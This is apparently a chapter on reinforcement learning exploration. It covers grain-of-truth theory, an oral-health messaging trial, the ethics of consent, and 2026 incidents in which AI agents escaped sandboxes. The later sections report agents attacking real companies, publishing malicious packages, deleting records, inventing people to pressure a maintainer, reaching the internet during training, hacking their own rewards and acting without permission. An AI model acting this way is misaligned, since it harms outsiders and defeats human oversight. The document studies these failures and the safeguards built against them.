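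### Learning about someone who is learning about you

Suppose the robot and the porter meet in the corridor every morning. Each chooses the window side or the wall side, and they block each other if they choose the same one. Each counts the other's past choices, expects the other to choose the more frequent side, and picks the opposite one. If the counts are equal, each picks the window side.

On the first morning both pick the window side. Each now expects the other to do so again, so both pick the wall side the next morning. The counts are then equal, both go back to the window side, and they block each other every morning. The robot correctly estimates that the porter uses the window side half the time, so it expects to get past on half of all mornings whichever side it picks, but it never does. More data won't correct this, because every model in which the porter has a fixed habit is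 wrong.

Realisability would require the robot's model class to contain the porter's actual way of learning, including what the porter thinks about the robot. In game theory, a condition called a grain of truth holds when each agent initially gives the other's actual policy a positive probability, however small. As *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) recounts, Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that if this condition holds in an infinitely repeated game and each agent acts optimally given its beliefs, the agents converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no agent can gain more than ε by changing only its own policy.

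The standard example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting always gives a higher reward in a single round, but both agents do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each agent believes the other will cooperate until some unknown date, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. The best reply to such an opponent is a policy of the same kind, so both agents have a grain of truth. They end up either cooperating forever or, after some finite time, defecting forever. Both outcomes are equilibria, but the second is much worse for both agents, so convergence to an equilibrium doesn't guarantee a good result.

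The condition is hard to satisfy with a broader class. If an agent considers every computable policy, acting optimally against all of them usually takes more computing power than computing any one of those policies does. The agent's own policy therefore falls outside the class, and two such agents can't have correct beliefs about each other. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) cites several impossibility results by Nachbar and by Foster and Young, which identify properties that no class with a grain of truth can have all at once.

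*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* constructs a large class that does work. But even with a grain of truth, an agent that acts optimally given its beliefs may never learn to act optimally in an unknown environment with other agents. For the agents to converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium, they must all use Thompson sampling, as Kosoy's agent does when it picks a hypothesis at random and follows the best policy for it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes progress on the grain of truth problem as slow.

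These results concern agents that all follow a prescribed method and have unlimited time to learn. A porter doesn't follow that method and has limited time, so a designer can't use the results to show that a model class contains the porter.

### A clinical trial with electric toothbrushes

Reinforcement learning algorithms have learned from people under controlled conditions. Oralytics, a phone app for people at risk of dental disease, decides when to send messages encouraging them to brush their teeth. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) describes a pilot with 10 participants in spring 2023 and a main trial with 70 participants that began that autumn. Each participant received a Bluetooth electric toothbrush with sensors and took part for 70 days.

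Twice a day, before each brushing time, the algorithm decided whether to send each person a message. According to *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022), the messages offered a chance to win a gift for oneself or a charity, commented on recent brushing or gave information about dental care.

The trial has 140 decisions per participant and 9,800 in total, far too few for an algorithm like E3. If ten yes-or-no facts described each situation, there would be 1,024 states with two actions each, and the trial would average fewer than five tries of each action in each state.

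The researchers therefore used a simpler method, which *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024) describes as a generalisation of a Thompson-sampling contextual bandit. A contextual bandit chooses each action based on the current situation, without planning ahead. It needs far less data as a result, but a basic bandit can't learn that frequent messages this week make people ignore messages next week. A designer can compensate by subtracting a small penalty from the reward for every message.

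The researchers had data from 32 people who used an earlier version of the toothbrush for 28 days. Nobody in that study received messages, so the data only showed how people brush without them. Until the trial began, the researchers had to rely on experts in dental and behavioural health for information on how people respond to messages.

In trials of this kind, researchers usually keep the probability of each action between fixed limits, however strongly the data favor one action. With limits of 20% and 80%, for example, a participant with 140 decision times would, on average, get at least 28 messages and be left alone at least 28 times. This variation lets researchers estimate the effect of the messages afterwards, but it also prevents the algorithm from ever switching to pure exploitation. Even if it correctly estimates that messages don't help a participant, it still has a 20% chance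 of sending one at each decision time.

**Fallback rules and monitoring.** An algorithm that acts in real time can fail when a toothbrush doesn't upload its data or a server crashes. A fallback rule specifies what the app does then, such as sending a message with probability 50%. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* presents a framework for planning such safeguards. The researchers used this framework to build an automatic monitoring system for Oralytics. Like E4's escape policy, a fallback has to be safe for the participant, but it must also leave usable data. Meeting both requirements is easy here because neither sending nor withholding a message is dangerous.

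**Ethics review.** Before such a trial can start, an ethics board has to approve it and the participants have to consent. The researchers also registered the Oralytics trial publicly. When a method only chooses between sending a message and staying silent, the board can read every message and judge the worst that either action could do, which it couldn't do for an agent that invents its own actions.

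*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* mainly reports results about the algorithm. The researchers resampled the trial data to re-evaluate their design choices and investigate how the algorithm behaved. An algorithm that adapts to noise can appear to have learned, for example, that one participant responds best in the evening. Rerunning it on resampled data in which messages have no effect shows how often such a pattern arises by chance. Resampling can't show whether the app improved anyone's dental health, which would require a comparison with people who didn't use it.

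Each new participant gives the algorithm a fresh start, much like a reset, but the participants themselves can't start over. At the planned rate of about five new people every two weeks, the last group would start roughly 16 weeks after the first had finished. If the algorithm pools everyone's data, the last group benefits from mistakes the algorithm made with the first. Few people would object to this when the mistake is an unwanted notification, but they might if it were a wrong dose of a drug.

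### Consent and unequal burdens

Unlike participants in a trial, people affected by a system that explores may not know that they are part of an experiment. *Exploring or Exploiting?* (Bird, Barocas and colleagues, 2016) points out that large-scale experiments on users are not new in computer science, but that systems which experiment autonomously raise social and ethical questions the field hasn't answered. It argues that these questions are urgent because such systems affect infrastructure that large populations depend on, including transport and healthcare.

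A navigation app might send some drivers down an unfamiliar road to find out how long it takes. The drivers haven't agreed to the experiment, and neither have the people who live on the road, who may not even use the app. Asking for consent would only partly solve the problem, because consent normally requires explaining the risks, and nobody can fully explain the risks of an untried action. A designer can at least tell people which actions are possible and what the worst outcome of each could be.

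The burden can also be very uneven. Suppose an algorithm serves 100,000 people, 1% of whom belong to a minority that responds differently. If it tries a new action on 100 people in each group before treating the action's effect as known, it experiments on 10% of the minority but only about 0.1% of the majority. If the designer puts everyone in one group instead, the minority bears no extra burden, but the algorithm may settle on an action that works only for the majority. E3 also experiments disproportionately on people in rare states, because it requires as many visits to a rare state as to a common one.

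The best reply to these objections is that people are also worse off if nobody experiments. In the earlier example of two treatments and a million patients, the switching rule gave the worse treatment to about 1,380 people during the trial. A doctor who picks one treatment at random and never compares them has a 50% chance of giving everyone the worse one, so on average 500,000 patients would get it.

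This is a strong argument for comparing treatments, but it doesn't justify experimenting on people without their consent, because the patients who are harmed are not the ones who benefit. It also holds only if the worse treatment is just somewhat worse. If the untested treatment might kill people, a trial of that size could do more harm than staying with the familiar one.

### The sandbox as a reset

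A language-model agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to carry out multi-step tasks. In reinforcement learning, the agent explores by attempting each task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In an evaluation, the agent attempts tasks in the same way, but the model doesn't change, so the results show what a fixed policy does.

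Developers generally run both in sandboxes, isolated computing environments that they can delete and rebuild after each attempt. Rebuilding the sandbox is meant to reset the agent's environment, as starting a new episode resets the robot's. This can undo any damage inside the sandbox, but it can't unsend an email to a stranger or restore a record deleted from somebody else's server.

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents had reached real systems or people during training or testing. None of them describes the events in terms of realisability or resets, so the links below to those premises are an interpretation.

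### Evaluations that reached real people

In July, OpenAI models escaped from a sealed sandbox during an evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) says that two employees had warned top executives about security months earlier. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time.

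Anthropic's incidents also happened in evaluations. In a detailed assessment, Anthropic describes four, all in tests of hacking ability that the same outside partner had built. The instructions stated that the agent was in a simulation without internet access, but it was in fact online. The consequences included these:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. It then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
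- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into other people's accounts, but stopped when it worked out that they were real.

Rebuilding the sandbox couldn't undo any of this, so the premise of a full reset failed in every case.

The agents also had the wrong model of their environment. Mythos 5 could represent the possibility that it was online, so this wasn't strictly a failure of realisability. But in its written reasoning, it kept describing the internet as simulated despite considerable evidence that it was real. DREEM would have discarded a candidate model that fitted the data so badly.

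Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but now attributes them partly to recklessness and to "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify its actions. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points during the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, its behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A better model of the environment would therefore not have been enough by itself.

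Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission to attack. When researchers added clues that it lacked permission, it attacked much less often. A rule requiring it to ask before acting on a real company might have prevented the damage, as asking a mentor does for the robot.

Anthropic later tested its models in a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did in roughly 30%. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about predicting what they would do in a real one.

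AISI's case was different because the testers had deliberately given the agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of hacking exercises with several models between 25 and 28 July. In ten of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it, but the volunteer refused. AISI has found no evidence of real harm, although it says several cases came close to causing it.

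Because the agents had internet access, resetting the sandbox could not undo everything they had done, even though no sandbox failed. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and files for others to use, and later agents found and used them. The runs were therefore no longer independent, and they no longer met DREEM's requirement that every episode start the same way.

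AISI cautions that these events were rare and that it can't say how likely they are elsewhere. Some agents had received faulty instructions that made the task appear impossible by permitted means, but others behaved the same way with complete instructions.

### Incidents and pauses during training

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model still in training gained limited access to the internet. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The model had used its access to reach a public chatbot, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Asking a chatbot a question does much less harm than deleting a company's records. But the model was exploring outside the environment its designers had chosen, so safety claims about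 that environment no longer covered it.

Four days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed six other safety incidents and announced a new process for reporting problems internally, as Fried and Sabin reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026).

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning, and found no other incident as severe as the four in its evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that the company froze all changes to its training environments for about a month in April. During that time it flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that an agent could earn by cheating.

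These faults violate an assumption behind the earlier examples, that the reward measures what the designer wants. If cheating earns the highest reward, an agent guaranteed to achieve near-optimal return will cheat effectively.

To find out how such tasks affect a model's behaviour, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that agents could exploit. In simulated tests, that model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. It behaved worse than the same model before this training and worse than several publicly available models. This is good evidence that flawed training tasks can cause such behaviour, but Anthropic doesn't claim they are the only cause of the real incidents.

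In February, Anthropic undid three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs that the model was learning to exploit its rewards. A rollback resets the agent but not its environment, so it can remove what the agent learned from a mistake without undoing any effect the mistake had on people.

After the July incidents, Anthropic stopped outside evaluations of hacking ability, and briefly its own, until new safeguards were in place. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company wanted time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. By the end of August most training had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still awaiting human review.

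OpenAI announced its own pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Under its new rules, if monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computation being monitored.

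A fast agent can do a lot in half an hour. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has since built a control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. But someone has to notice the problem before giving that order. AISI shut down its runs within an hour of its alert, but the behaviour had already been going on for three days.

### Safety cases before training continues

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), published on 28 September, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI would apply the idea earlier, during training.

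A safety case is supposed to show people that an agent can safely continue, whereas an agent uses E3's switching test to decide when it can stop exploring.

The Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), by 卜, describes how the reviews would work. Someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. After investigating a serious incident, the company publishes its findings.

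The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026) notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside the company or by customers. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or nuclear power. An aircraft designer can test a part until it breaks, but the developer of a new model has to predict how it will behave in situations it has never encountered. E4's designer had the same problem with unknown states.

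Such a case also has to state how much harm to outsiders is acceptable. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Sean Heelan, who argues that a company should train this way only if it can guarantee that it won't interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses. Mowshowitz would accept some expected interference if the company could easily afford to pay for the damage and did so. Heelan is in effect asking for a certified safe set, and Mowshowitz for a harm budget. A budget makes sense for an hour of server downtime, but much less sense when the damage has no known limit, which Mowshowitz also treats as a very different situation. Compensation also can't return someone who has suffered permanent harm to their earlier state, as a reset would.

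OpenAI's later rules for training are closer to Heelan's position. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI concluded that developers should train frontier models without live internet access and shouldn't rely on sandboxes alone. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release.

Training an agent in a sandbox keeps outsiders out of the training environment, but the agent then first deals with real people and live systems after training. A guarantee about its performance in the sandbox wouldn't cover those encounters. OpenAI withheld the model GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it went ahead with tasks in internal tests without asking the user for permission.

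InfoCom reports that by 1 December, OpenAI was proposing shared standards for all developers. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass a set level of capability. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits. Anthropic had meanwhile delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, which it said was unrelated to any safety incident.
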